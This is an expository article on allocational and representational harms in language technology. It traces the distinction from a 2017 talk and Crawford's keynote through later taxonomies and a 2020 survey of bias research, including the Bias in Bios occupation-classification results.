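# Allocational and representational harms in language technology and its training data

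## What allocational and representational harms are

Chien and Danks (2024) note in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that researchers commonly divide the harm a biased computer system does to social groups into two kinds. Allocational harm, also called allocative harm, is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) used these definitions in *Language (Technology) is Power* for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

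A résumé screener can cause allocational harm. Suppose a program scores several hundred job applications and a recruiter reads only the top twenty. If the program marks applicants down for having attended a women's college, some women lose interviews that equally qualified men get. Search autocompletion, which guesses the rest of a query as somebody types, isn't used to allocate interviews or loans, but it can cause representational harm. For example, researchers have pointed to the endings a search engine suggested for "jews should", which showed an offensive picture of Jews to everyone who typed those words.

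### Where the terms come from

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction in a 2017 talk titled "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning". They gave it in Philadelphia at the 29 October meeting of SIGCIS, the Special Interest Group in Computing, Information, and Society, which was part of the annual meeting of the Society for the History of Technology. The meeting's announcement, *Measure, Model, Mix* (2017), called for work on the historical conditions of computation. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a later taxonomy, credits the four speakers with the first discussion of allocative harms in the machine learning community.

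No full text of the talk seems to exist. Architexturez's copy of the call for papers (2017) shows that applicants had to send an abstract of 350 to 400 words and a one-page CV, so the speakers may never have written a paper. Readers know the definitions through a keynote Crawford gave that December and later papers that cite the talk. Even *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), which Wallach, one of the speakers, co-wrote, credits the talk with the concept but quotes its definition from a 2021 work by Su Lin Blodgett.

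Crawford's keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", reached a much larger audience at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, held that year in Long Beach, California. WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* put the conference's attendance at nearly 8,000. The AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, links to a recording of the keynote. Two months later, Crawford told the Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that the keynote had presented new joint work with the other three. They had reviewed the existing computer science papers on bias and found that most called a system biased when it deprived somebody of a job, bail or access to credit. This definition left out the denigration of a whole community when no such loss was involved. The four seem not to have published the review, so outsiders cannot check how complete it was. However, *Taxonomizing and Measuring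 Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image tagging that Barocas and Wallach co-wrote, makes the same observation about much of the foundational research on fairness.

Part of the trouble was that "bias" has different meanings in different fields. In statistics it can mean a systematic difference between a sample and a population, while in law it means a judgment based on preconceived notions instead of facts. A system can be unbiased in the machine learning sense and still give a biased result in the legal sense, according to a report of the keynote on Packt Hub, a site for programmers. Crawford's working definition of bias was a skew that produces a type of harm. Under that definition, showing bias requires both finding a skew and explaining what harm it does.

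The wording of these definitions has changed slightly as researchers have restated them. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford described an allocative harm as occurring when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Read literally, this includes every refused loan, even those a bank was right to refuse. Blodgett and colleagues add the word "unfairly". For representational harm, Crawford spoke of systems that "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". This is a narrower test than showing a group in a less favourable light, since a search engine could make a powerful group look bad without subordinating anybody. Katzman and colleagues focus on how a system's outputs can affect what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society.

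### Crawford's contrasts and the "root" claim

Crawford contrasted the two kinds of harm on several points, including how quickly they take effect. Allocational harm is immediate and happens at an identifiable moment, such as when a screener denies an applicant an interview. Representational harm affects attitudes and beliefs over the long term.

Allocational harms are also easy to count. An auditor can compare interview rates for men and women with similar qualifications. It is much harder to formalise how ten thousand sightings of an antisemitic autocompletion affect the standing of Jews, or to track the effect over time. Finally, allocational harms occur in single, mostly economic transactions, such as a loan or a hire, while representational harms are cultural and diffuse. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) gives this contrast as the main reason computer scientists have neglected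 representational harms, which cultural and institutional settings keep in place.

These contrasts are rough. An offensive suggestion appears on a screen at a definite moment, and anyone can count how many of a thousand queries produce one, but the effect on the people who read it is hard to measure. Allocational harms can be slow too, since a family that cannot get a mortgage may feel the loss for decades. The contrasts describe how easily an outsider can observe each kind of harm and are a poor guide to how much either kind matters.

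Crawford also claimed that representational harm lies at the root of allocational harm. The keynote's example was a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements associate Blackness with crime, which is a representational harm. An employer who searches for an applicant's name may then see the advertisement and turn the applicant down, which is an allocational harm. Sweeney observed the pattern in the advertisements, but the employer's reaction is a plausible inference. Crawford added that the stereotype also does harm outside hiring, because it affects how people understand Black Americans socially.

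Sources differ on how often representational harms are the root of allocative ones. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, report the claim as covering all forms of allocative harm, and so does Packt Hub. Later sources are more careful. *The Ethics of AI in Education* says representational harms "often" lie at the root of allocative ones, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, describes them as "often upstream". The weaker version is easier to defend. A résumé screener might reject applicants with foreign degrees simply because it misreads the format of their transcripts, and it is hard to find a demeaning depiction behind that error. One could reply that failing to recognise these applicants is itself a representational harm, but then the claim comes close to being true by definition.

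Both versions treat representational harm as important in itself, not only for what it leads to. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* calls it damaging in its own right and cites the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that stereotypes can be "controlling images" that justify oppression. Blodgett and colleagues draw on Collins for the same point.

### Five types of representational harm

The keynote divided representational harm into five types: stereotyping, recognition, denigration, under-representation and ex-nomination. Packt Hub's report gives examples of four of them but mistakenly heads the list "5 types of allocative harms". None of the examples is about someone failing to get a resource, and *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) defines all five types and places them under representational harm.

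Stereotyping repeats a common and often negative depiction of a group. One of Crawford's examples came from a 2016 paper on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and lie close together when the words occur in similar contexts. The paper examined how close gendered pronouns were to the names of occupations. Another example was Google Translate. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating from Turkish into English must often guess which one to use. Translating "she is a doctor" into Turkish and back may therefore produce "he is a doctor".

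Recognition harms occur when a system erases a group or makes it invisible. In the narrow sense, recognition is technical, such as whether software detects a face in a picture. Crawford mentioned Nikon cameras that wrongly detected blinking in Asian faces and HP software that had trouble with darker skin. In the broad sense, recognition concerns respect, dignity and personhood. Stańczak and Augenstein keep only the narrow sense and define this type as inaccuracy in recognition tasks. Their definition is close to what later authors call quality-of-service harm, where a system works less well for some groups than for others. As an example from language technology, Blodgett and colleagues cite work by the linguist Emily Bender on people who become invisible to search engines because of the way they use language.

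Denigration is the use of offensive or historically derogatory terms for a group. The "jews should" suggestions are an example. In the best-known case of an offensive image label, Google Photos tagged an image of Black people as "gorillas". Katzman and colleagues point out that neither the tag nor the photograph would have been a problem alone. The harm came from pairing them, which a list of forbidden words could prevent only by banning the tag for everyone, including people with photos of actual gorillas.

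Under-representation means that a group appears disproportionately seldom. In Crawford's example, an image search for "CEOs" returned a page of mostly white men, with a single woman at the very bottom. On the podcast, Crawford said that the first woman was quite often CEO Barbie. Judging whether a group's share is disproportionate requires a baseline, which could be the actual share of women among chief executives or their share of the population. The same page of results can under-represent women by one baseline but not by the other. Crawford saw this difficulty and asked whether "neutral" should mean the world as it is today, given its long history of discrimination.

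Ex-nomination is the practice of leaving the dominant group unnamed, so that it passes for the norm. Stańczak and Augenstein give the example of a man being called a "politician" and a woman a "female politician". Each phrase may be accurate wherever it occurs, but the harm comes from the pattern across many texts of specifying sex only for women.

A single output can fall under several types. The page of chief executives under-represents women and repeats a stereotype about who runs companies. Later work often groups representational harms into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure.

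### From text in a corpus to harm

Most of Crawford's examples came from search engines, cameras and translation programs. Much current research concerns language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Developers first train the model on a pretraining corpus, a huge collection of text that comes largely from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next, by lowering the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does in the corpus, the model will tend to give "she" the higher probability, even though nobody wrote a rule about nurses. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers and human ratings, which can weaken such a pattern or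 hide it.

Before training, developers run the corpus through filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove text. Filters are useful because raw web pages include spam, pornography and error messages. A classifier scores each document, perhaps for quality or toxicity, and discards those on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest filter, a blocklist, removes every document that contains a listed word, regardless of context. If the list includes a word for a sexual minority, it removes a support group's page along with the pornography. Crawford raised this kind of problem in the keynote when discussing the removal of problematic data, asking "who gets to decide which terms should be removed".

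Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of text as positive or negative. Some programs add up the scores of individual words from a dictionary, while others learn from labelled examples, such as product reviews with star ratings. A company might use one to sort customer complaints. Sentiment bias can arise in the scoring program, which may rate a sentence differently when only the name in it changes. It can also arise in a language model, which may write more warmly about one group than another. Researchers use sentiment programs to detect this difference in warmth, so a biased program can distort their measurements.

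The text left in a corpus after filtering influences how a model behaves. That behaviour then influences a decision, such as whom to interview, or a reader's belief about a group, and harm follows from the decision or belief. The corpus is only one source of harm. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) identifies seven possible sources between data collection and deployment. Dobbe and colleagues also describe systems that developers update with people's clicks and likes, so that a bias in the output returns as data and grows.

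Much confusion comes from treating one link in the chain as the whole chain. Corvi and colleagues complain that the literature on AI uses "harm" both for what a system does and for the effects of what it does, and they keep the two apart. On their account, an output can entrench a harmful social hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, before any reader's beliefs have changed. The representational branch of the chain may therefore be shorter than the allocational one, which always needs a decision that gives or withholds something. Evidence about one link must therefore be combined with evidence about the next. A count of words in a corpus shows what a model could learn from, and a test of the model's outputs can show whether it behaves differently toward different groups. A record of a refused job establishes that somebody lost an opportunity, but not whether the model's training text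 had anything to do with it.

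## How later theory has revised the two categories

Since 2017, researchers have argued about whether allocational and representational harm cover enough kinds of harm, and about what a representational harm is. The first question is mostly about how to classify particular cases. The second matters more for research, because its answer determines whether researchers can find such a harm by reading a model's outputs or have to study the people who read them.

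### Quality of service and other additions

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a review by Renee Shelby and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to extend the two categories. They gathered 172 works on harm from algorithms and sorted the harms into five themes. Three already had names in machine learning: representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm. They added interpersonal harm, where a system damages relations between people or a person's control over their own life, and societal harm, which ranges from misinformation to pollution.

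Quality-of-service harm matters most for language technology. Shelby and colleagues cite a study of automatic speech recognition that found word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The software works worse for Black users, but they have the same software as everyone else, so it is odd to say that somebody withheld a resource. The software also hasn't depicted Black people in any way. Shelby and colleagues divide the damage into alienation when a program fails to understand its user, extra labour when users change how they speak to suit it, and the loss of some or all of the benefit that other people get.

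The original two categories arguably cover this already. *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, by Maribeth Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind, defines allocational harm as an inequitable distribution of "resources, opportunities, or services", and a working speech recogniser is a service. Crawford's "recognition" harms also included cameras that failed on some faces. Such cases were therefore familiar by 2022, and the open question was whether they deserved a separate category.

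In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) draws on political philosophy to object to treating unfairness as a problem of resource allocation at all. A principle of distributive justice has a measure, which is the thing to distribute, and a rule for distributing it. "Equal income", for example, takes income as the measure and equality as the rule. Researchers who describe unfairness as a misallocation of resources have therefore chosen resources as the measure before any debate about it.

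Philosophers such as Amartya Sen prefer to measure capabilities, meaning what people are able to do, because the same resource is less useful to some people than to others. People with disabilities are the standard example. The speech recogniser also fits this argument well, since two users can have the same software but only one can reliably dictate a letter with it. Defenders of John Rawls, whose theory Sen was criticising, can point out that Rawls's list of resources includes opportunities, rights and liberties as well as money. Lundgard thinks even this list misses disadvantages that come from social and political relations between people.

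Rauh and colleagues added a third category for a more practical reason. They compared 17 benchmarks, or standard tests for language models, and found that none directly measured unfair allocation. Ten measured representational harm and seven measured whether a model performed a task equally well for different groups, with one measuring both. They called this last property capability fairness, a term unrelated to Sen's capabilities. A model has it if its performance is equal across groups or justifiably different.

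Capability fairness is wider than quality of service because it also covers differences in how well a model handles questions about different groups. A model falls short if it answers questions about women scientists less accurately than questions about men, even if every user gets the same wrong answers. But tests of capability fairness measure performance as a proxy for harm. Rauh and colleagues say that such tests are easier to build than tests of real-world outcomes, and that gaps in performance might be expected to cause harm later. A gap on a benchmark may never affect anybody, for instance if no one uses the model for that task.

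The interpersonal and societal themes are further from the 2017 distinction. In one case from Shelby and colleagues' review, a woman who had recently left a controlling partner was driving when her air conditioning cut out, and she then learned that a second person was connected to her car through its app. This would be a harm even if men and women suffered it equally often, whereas the original two categories concern differences between groups. That is a good reason to include such cases on a general safety checklist, but a weaker reason to think that the account of unfairness between groups was incomplete.

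The review also can't show that its five themes are naturally distinct. The reviewers used "allocative harm" and "representational harm" as search terms because both already dominated the field, and they kept established categories wherever the literature agreed on them. They warn of grey areas, and they list alienation under both representational and quality-of-service harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sorts evaluation measures by the same scheme, reports that many measures fit several types. It places measures of "who receives disproportionate errors or benefits" under representational harm, though they seem closer to allocation or quality of service.

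### Aspirational harms

Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, propose a further category, aspirational harm, which occurs when AI outputs shrink or distort the stock of concepts, images and stories that people use to imagine what they could become. Suppose a careers chatbot, designed to encourage girls to go into science, keeps presenting one type of successful woman, who is resilient and thrives in male-dominated workplaces. The chatbot hasn't taken an opportunity from anyone and the portrait is flattering, but a girl who isn't like that may conclude that science is not for her.

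They argue that aspirational harms are distinct from ordinary representational harms, though they expect some readers to disagree. On their view, a representational harm occurs when a portrayal misstates a group's standing or worth, for example by showing women as less capable of leadership. An aspirational harm can occur even when the portrayal represents the group's worth accurately. Their example is AI images and stories that repeatedly put women, and not men, in nurturing roles. The pattern may be statistically accurate and imply no disrespect, but it still narrows what people imagine a woman can be.

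This argument depends heavily on a narrow definition of representational harm. Corvi and colleagues count positive and neutral stereotypes as stereotyping, so for them the endlessly nurturing woman is a standard case. Chien and Danks list "reduction in options considered" as a type of representational harm, which is nearly the same effect that the new category describes. The case for the new category looks stronger when an output depicts no group at all. Fazelpour and Magnani imagine an example that neither original category covers, in which AI search summaries consistently present existing social arrangements as normal or inevitable, so that readers stop thinking they could change them.

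They offer little evidence that aspirational harms occur. Their one test, which they call informal, asked the image generator DALL-E to show Iranian girls outside their school in 2040. The program added drones and holographic tablets but left social and political norms largely unchanged, although Iranian schoolgirls had recently joined protests against compulsory hijabs. The test shows what future the program drew by default for one kind of request. They also cite experiments in which biased AI text shifted people's political attitudes. These experiments make an effect on aspirations plausible but don't demonstrate it.

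### Harm in the output or in the reader

If a chatbot produces the sentence "Women are terrible at math", Katzman and colleagues would look for the harm in the output and in its effect on the standing of women. They study image tagging, in which a program attaches descriptive words to pictures, but their categories carry over to sentences fairly easily. They list four things a system can do to a social group: stereotype, demean, erase or reify it. To reify a group is to treat it as natural and fixed, as a program does when it sorts every face into one of two genders. A system demeans a religious group by tagging its wedding clothes as a "costume", and erases Judaism if it has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

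The example sentence is a stereotype on this account because it states an overgeneralised belief that helps keep women in a subordinate position. It harms women as a group, including those who never see it. Katzman and colleagues class harms to particular people separately, as individual harms. For example, a program that labels a nonbinary person as a man denies that person the chance to say who they are. A pattern of such labels can also cause representational harms.

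This approach lets researchers work from a system's outputs, but no single test is conclusive. To look for stereotyping, they could check whether the system ever uses the tag "girly", compare how often it gives men and women tags for professions, or compare how accurately it applies "doctor" to each. Katzman and colleagues found that every kind of test they reviewed could be used to measure all four harms, so readers can't tell from a bias score alone which harm its designers meant to measure.

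Fixing one harm can make another worse. Removing gender tags stops a system from reifying gender, but the system may then describe a photograph of suffragists on a march as "people", "walking" and "street", which hides what the march was about.

Chien and Danks think that definitions based on observable behaviour mistake the evidence of harm for the harm itself. In a search of earlier papers that they admit was not comprehensive, they found nine kinds of representational harm. All but one were defined by something observable, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They call these definitions "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied conduct and set aside inner experience.

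Critics argue that behaviourist definitions assume people who see a negative association come to accept it, although readers can draw on their own experience to reject it. They also object that the definitions leave open whether a biased output causes inequality or only reflects it. Some unflattering associations may also be acceptable. For example, a model that links low education with poor credit may be describing the economy correctly, and removing the link could lead lenders to approve people for loans without the support they need.

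Chien and Danks instead define a representational harm as a change in someone's beliefs, attention, feelings or other mental states that could harm an individual. They list six types, along with psychological questionnaires that could help measure them. A student who reads "Women are terrible at math" might stop considering engineering. Another might become anxious about confirming the stereotype. A third might work so hard to disprove it that she neglects her sleep, which counts because the list includes the strain of defying a stereotype. Under this definition, the sentence doesn't harm a reader who laughs and forgets it.

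The account can also explain harm from outputs that look harmless line by line. In Chien and Danks's main example, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list that includes Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar. Every player on the list is a man, and a girl who plays soccer may come away thinking of it as a male sport. Chien and Danks pose this as a question and did not test what any user came to believe.

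These harms would be hard to measure. A questionnaire about self-esteem doesn't measure the harm that low self-esteem does, and researchers would have to give it before and after a conversation whose subject they can't predict. Some effects might take decades to appear, and by then they would be very difficult to trace to one conversation. Chien and Danks raise these problems themselves and concede that researchers may often have to use existing behavioural measures as signs of a hidden mental change. The dispute therefore affects what researchers may conclude from a test more than which tests they run.

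Defining a representational harm as a mental change that could result in harm also raises objections of principle. The definition relies on some other account of harm, and it implies that a harm need not be unjust. A chatbot that shows more women when asked for a picture of a computer scientist may make it harder for some men to see themselves in the job, and Chien and Danks accept that these men lose something. They reply that the men were arguably never entitled to the advantage, so removing it may be permissible. This reply is reasonable, but it means that a researcher who has measured a mental change must still argue that it was unfair.

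Fazelpour and Magnani hold instead that a portrayal that misstates a group's worth harms the group whether or not any effect follows. They compare this to the philosophical idea that people can wrong others merely by what they believe about them. On this view, the sentence about women does harm even if its only reader forgets it at once. This fits the common view that an insult is bad even when it fails to hurt. Their account doesn't help anyone estimate how serious the harm is, which presumably depends on who reads the sentence and what they do next.

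Not all researchers have adopted Chien and Danks's use of "representational harm". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites them for the statement that language models do representational harm when they "propagate negative or skewed representations of social groups". This defines the harm by a model's output, which Chien and Danks argued against.

### Representational harm as a speech act

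Corvi and colleagues try to clarify this dispute with speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in a 1962 book. The theory distinguishes the words someone says (locution), the act they perform in saying them (illocution), and the effects, intended or not (perlocution). When a dinner guest asks "Can you pass the salt?", the illocution is a request, and one possible perlocution is that somebody passes the salt.

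In the example, the locution is the string of words "Women are terrible at math". The illocution is an assertion that stereotypes women. The perlocutionary effects are its consequences, such as a reader's anxiety or a student's choice of degree. Some versions of the theory explain the act by the speaker's intention, but Corvi and colleagues reject the idea that language models have intentions. On their account, an output works as an assertion because hearers interpret it by the ordinary conventions of language.

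Corvi and colleagues treat representational harm as an effect, namely the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. A social hierarchy is a systematic ordering of people or groups that gives some more power, status, resources or opportunities than others. They argue that reproducing a picture of the world that contains such an ordering entrenches it further. On their account, this happens at the moment of output, whatever readers come to believe.

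Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are acts that have this effect. Corvi and colleagues classify "Women are terrible at math" as stereotyping. The other sentences below are variations that fit patterns in their taxonomy.

| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as like one another and unlike other people, and treats the trait as a mark of truly belonging to the group | "Women are terrible at math" |
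| Demeaning | Disempowers a group by setting it apart, without treating the trait as a mark of belonging | "Women are such babies about math" |
| Erasing | Presents a hierarchy as simpler, or the people in it as more alike, than they really are | "There are no women mathematicians" |

The distinction between stereotyping and demeaning is subtle. Saying that women are terrible at math suggests that a woman who is good at it is less of a woman, and this suggestion about who truly belongs to the group makes the sentence a stereotype. But Corvi and colleagues class "Gay men are not very masculine" as stereotyping and "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" as demeaning, and it isn't obvious why the sentence about bisexuals lacks the same suggestion. They expect their scheme to reduce disagreement among people who label outputs, because labellers would match sentences to specific patterns instead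 of judging how offensive they are. They leave testing this to future work.

The framework clears up some confusion. Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 list of representational harms includes a lack of public participation, which is an effect on people, so no study of outputs alone could detect it. But Corvi and colleagues understate their disagreement with Chien and Danks when they present Chien and Danks's list of effects as a complement to their own list of acts. Corvi and colleagues find harm in the sentence about women even if it changes nobody's mind, whereas Chien and Danks do not.

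Also, probably no one can observe a hierarchy becoming more entrenched at the moment a chatbot prints a sentence, since a survey taken a second later would show no change. The closest available answer to this problem is a list of five mechanisms by which language entrenches a hierarchy. A sentence can activate the hierarchy by mentioning it or its groups, assert that it is right, justify it with a reason, enforce it by urging people to act on it, or restructure it, for instance by denying that one of its groups exists. Activation is necessary for entrenchment but not sufficient. "Gay people may experience discrimination in their professional or social circles" activates a hierarchy without entrenching it. "Women are terrible at math" would count as entrenching because it also supplies a reason for ranking men above women.

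These criteria are usable, but they all concern the sentence itself. Someone who applies them reads an output closely but doesn't observe any separate effect. A defender could accept this and say that entrenchment consists in repetition. A hierarchy exists partly in what people keep saying, so each new instance adds to it by definition. That makes the claim impossible to refute and gives no way to compare one remark in a private chat with a million public ones. In practice, a test for entrenchment is a test of outputs, and finding the consequences still requires the kind of study that Chien and Danks describe.

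Placing the harm at the moment of output also conflicts somewhat with the claim that an output's meaning depends on a human hearer. If a model generates the sentence in an automated test and nobody reads it, it is unclear whether the model has stereotyped anyone.

Another difficulty is that many biases show up only across a large number of outputs. Rauh and colleagues distinguish instance harms, such as a single slur, from distributional harms, which appear in aggregate. The sentence "He was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male causes a distributional harm.

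Corvi and colleagues look at single utterances. One example is "Sally is terrible at math", which FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 labelled prompts and AI responses, counts as stereotyping to a lesser degree. Corvi and colleagues decline to call it stereotyping, because Sally may not be a woman, or even human, and the remark might be accurate. This is sensible for one sentence, but if a model wrote it ten times as often about Sally as about Steve, judging each sentence separately would miss the pattern. They acknowledge that their framework would need some adaptation to deal with distributions.

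Erasure is hard to handle for a related reason, since it often consists of leaving something out. Under the new definition, erasure involves making a hierarchy look simpler than it is, so a researcher has to know what the hierarchy is actually like. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) can only "speculate" that the intended baseline is an accurate representation of social groups and their members. The same paper suggests that an empty output could be an alternative to a sentence denying that a group exists. But Katzman and colleagues count a missing tag as erasure, so by their account an empty output could itself be a harm.

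### Allocation and quality of service as "enactment"

In an appendix, Corvi and colleagues extend the scheme to allocational and quality-of-service harms. These harms occur when the effects of an output include enacting a harmful social hierarchy, which means distributing power, status, resources or opportunities in line with it.

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to assess a woman for an actuarial job, and it answers that women are terrible at math. The answer causes a representational harm immediately, because it entrenches a hierarchy. If the employer rejects her because of it, the rejection enacts the same hierarchy and she also suffers an allocational harm. If the employer ignores the answer and hires her, only the representational harm remains. Allocational harm can come at the time of the output or later, depending on whether a person reviews the decision. Quality-of-service harm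 usually comes at once, because the bad answer is the poor service.

This weakens the case for treating quality of service as a fully separate category. Both harms distribute something according to a hierarchy, and the main difference the appendix gives is how soon they take effect. A researcher might still separate them, because testing a speech recogniser can show poor service directly, while testing a résumé screener can't show what the recruiter did.

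Enactment is also defined more narrowly than allocational harm usually is, because it requires a distribution that follows an existing hierarchy. A screener that arbitrarily rejected qualified applicants from an advantaged group would distribute jobs unfairly between groups, but it would not enact a hierarchy in this sense.

The appendix also does not list the kinds of act that enact a hierarchy, although the main text does this for stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Such a list would be difficult to write. If a program marks down a résumé because the applicant is a woman, a score of 41 out of 100 contains no insult and no sign of the reason for it.

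## What reviews of the literature and interviews with practitioners found

Language researchers have often worried about allocational harm but seldom measured it, perhaps because it is hard to see in a system's output. The main evidence for this pattern comes from Blodgett and colleagues, who read 146 papers on "bias" in language systems and compared the harm each paper cited as its motivation with the harm its methods addressed.

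### The 2020 survey

Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in computational linguistics, for papers available before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They kept those about social bias, leaving out research on speech and studies that used language software to measure prejudice in society. They then followed citations to and from the papers they had kept. Finally, they checked machine learning, human-computer interaction and web conferences and found no additional papers, so they probably missed little. The largest group, 54 papers, dealt with word embeddings. Another 20 dealt with coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

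They sorted the papers' motivations and techniques into six categories. A technique here means a quantitative method for measuring or reducing bias.

| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with this technique |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms other than stereotyping | 52 | 43 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Vague or missing | 23 | 0 |
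| Surveys, meta-analyses and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The columns add up to more than 146 because one paper could fall into several categories. Representational harms other than stereotyping are a broad category that includes degrading language, under-representation and what later authors usually call quality-of-service harm. "Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group, such as a sentiment score that changes when the name in a sentence is changed.

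The mismatch between motivations and techniques for allocational harm is even larger than the totals suggest. According to the lists in the survey's appendix, only two of the 30 papers that gave allocational harm as a motivation also had a technique for it. The other two papers with such a technique had vague motivations or none. Six of the 30, though, were surveys or frameworks, which one wouldn't expect to measure much. More papers had techniques for stereotyping than gave it as a motivation, partly because 14 of the 23 papers with vague or missing motivations used such techniques.

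Papers with the same stated topic could be about different things. Blodgett and colleagues found that papers used "racial bias" to describe both word embeddings that placed African American names near unpleasant words and programs that rated tweets in African American English (AAE) as more offensive than other tweets. The embeddings concern how a system represents the people a text is about, while the tweet ratings concern how it treats the people who write. Of the papers reviewed, 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, and many of these were concerned with a system's performance.

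### What the four papers measured

All four papers on allocational harm used the same task, predicting people's occupations from their online biographies. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) created the task in *Bias in Bios*, using 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies covered 28 occupations, and each opened by stating the person's occupation, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers hid this sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiters might use such a classifier to find candidates online.

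They measured bias as a gap in true positive rates. The true positive rate for women surgeons is the share of them that the classifier correctly labels as surgeons:

TPR(women, surgeon) = P(predicted surgeon | woman who is a surgeon)

The gap is this rate minus the rate for men. Their simplest classifier, which used only a record of which words appeared in a biography, identified 54.5% of women surgeons and 71% of men. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so their share of the surgeons whom the classifier correctly identified was

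(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 0.116

or 11.6%. A recruiter who relied on the classifier would therefore start with a pool of surgeons even more male than the one in the data. The same thing tended to happen in other occupations, where the classifier usually did worse on whichever gender was in the minority. Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed the gaps but didn't close them, since words such as "husband" still gave clues to a person's gender.

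The other three papers tried to reduce gaps of this kind. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) penalized the classifier during training when its confidence in the right answer varied with a person's name. They also tried this on a dataset about whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The best version cut a summary measure of the gender gap from 0.299 to 0.163 and of the race gap from 0.120 to 0.080, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, that dataset contained no names, so they invented names to match each person's recorded race and gender.

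Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested a standard remedy for stereotyped word embeddings, which removes the gender component from neutral words but keeps it in words like "she". It increased the average gender gap in true positive rates from 0.091 to 0.119. They attribute the increase to the loss of faint gender associations in neutral words, which make up about 95% of the words in a biography and had been masking the clear signal from the pronouns. When they removed the gender component from every word, including pronouns, the gap fell to 0.069.

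Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) extended the task to Spanish, German and French in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*. Multilingual systems often align the embeddings of one language with those of another, so that words with similar meanings lie close together. For Spanish biographies, aligning the Spanish embeddings with English widened the average accuracy gap between men and women from 6.56 to 7.13 percentage points, while aligning them with French narrowed it to 4.32.

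Even the survey's count of four papers on allocational harms is generous, because none of them records anyone being given or refused anything. The people in the biographies weren't applying for jobs through the classifier, and De-Arteaga and colleagues write only of "potential allocation harms". A classifier that recognises women surgeons less reliably than male ones arguably gives women a worse service, which becomes an allocational harm if somebody uses the classifier to recruit.

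### Imagined effects on hiring

Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers conflated the two kinds of harm in their motivations, naming an immediate representational harm, such as stereotyping, alongside a more distant allocational harm. When the immediate harm was stereotyping, the distant one was usually an imagined effect on résumé filtering. Many of the papers used such an effect to justify studying a particular behaviour without measuring the effect.

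One of the survey's examples, *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, 2018), warns that a résumé filter built on biased embeddings may discriminate against candidates because of their names, but its technique addresses only stereotyping in the embeddings. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to have this mismatch between the harm they warned about and the one they addressed, because developers often use embeddings as a component of other systems.

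The argument relies on something like Crawford's claim that representational harm is the root of allocational harm. That may be true of a particular résumé filter, but a researcher has to test it, because Prost and colleagues found that a method designed to make embeddings less stereotyped made an occupation classifier less fair. The assumption is still common. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, published six years after the survey, calls allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias". A later section describes research that has since compared some bias metrics with the outcomes of simulated decisions.

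The argument also seems to imply that a stereotype matters only if it eventually keeps someone from getting a job. If a company showed that its résumé filter ignored the stereotypes in its embeddings, the stated reason for worrying about them would no longer apply, even if the same embeddings shaped what millions of people saw in search results.

### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues recommended three changes in how researchers work. First, researchers should draw on scholarship outside computing about language and social hierarchies, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Second, they should state explicitly why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom. Third, they should study how people use language by engaging with the communities that a system affects, and question the power that technologists have over those communities, including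 by asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

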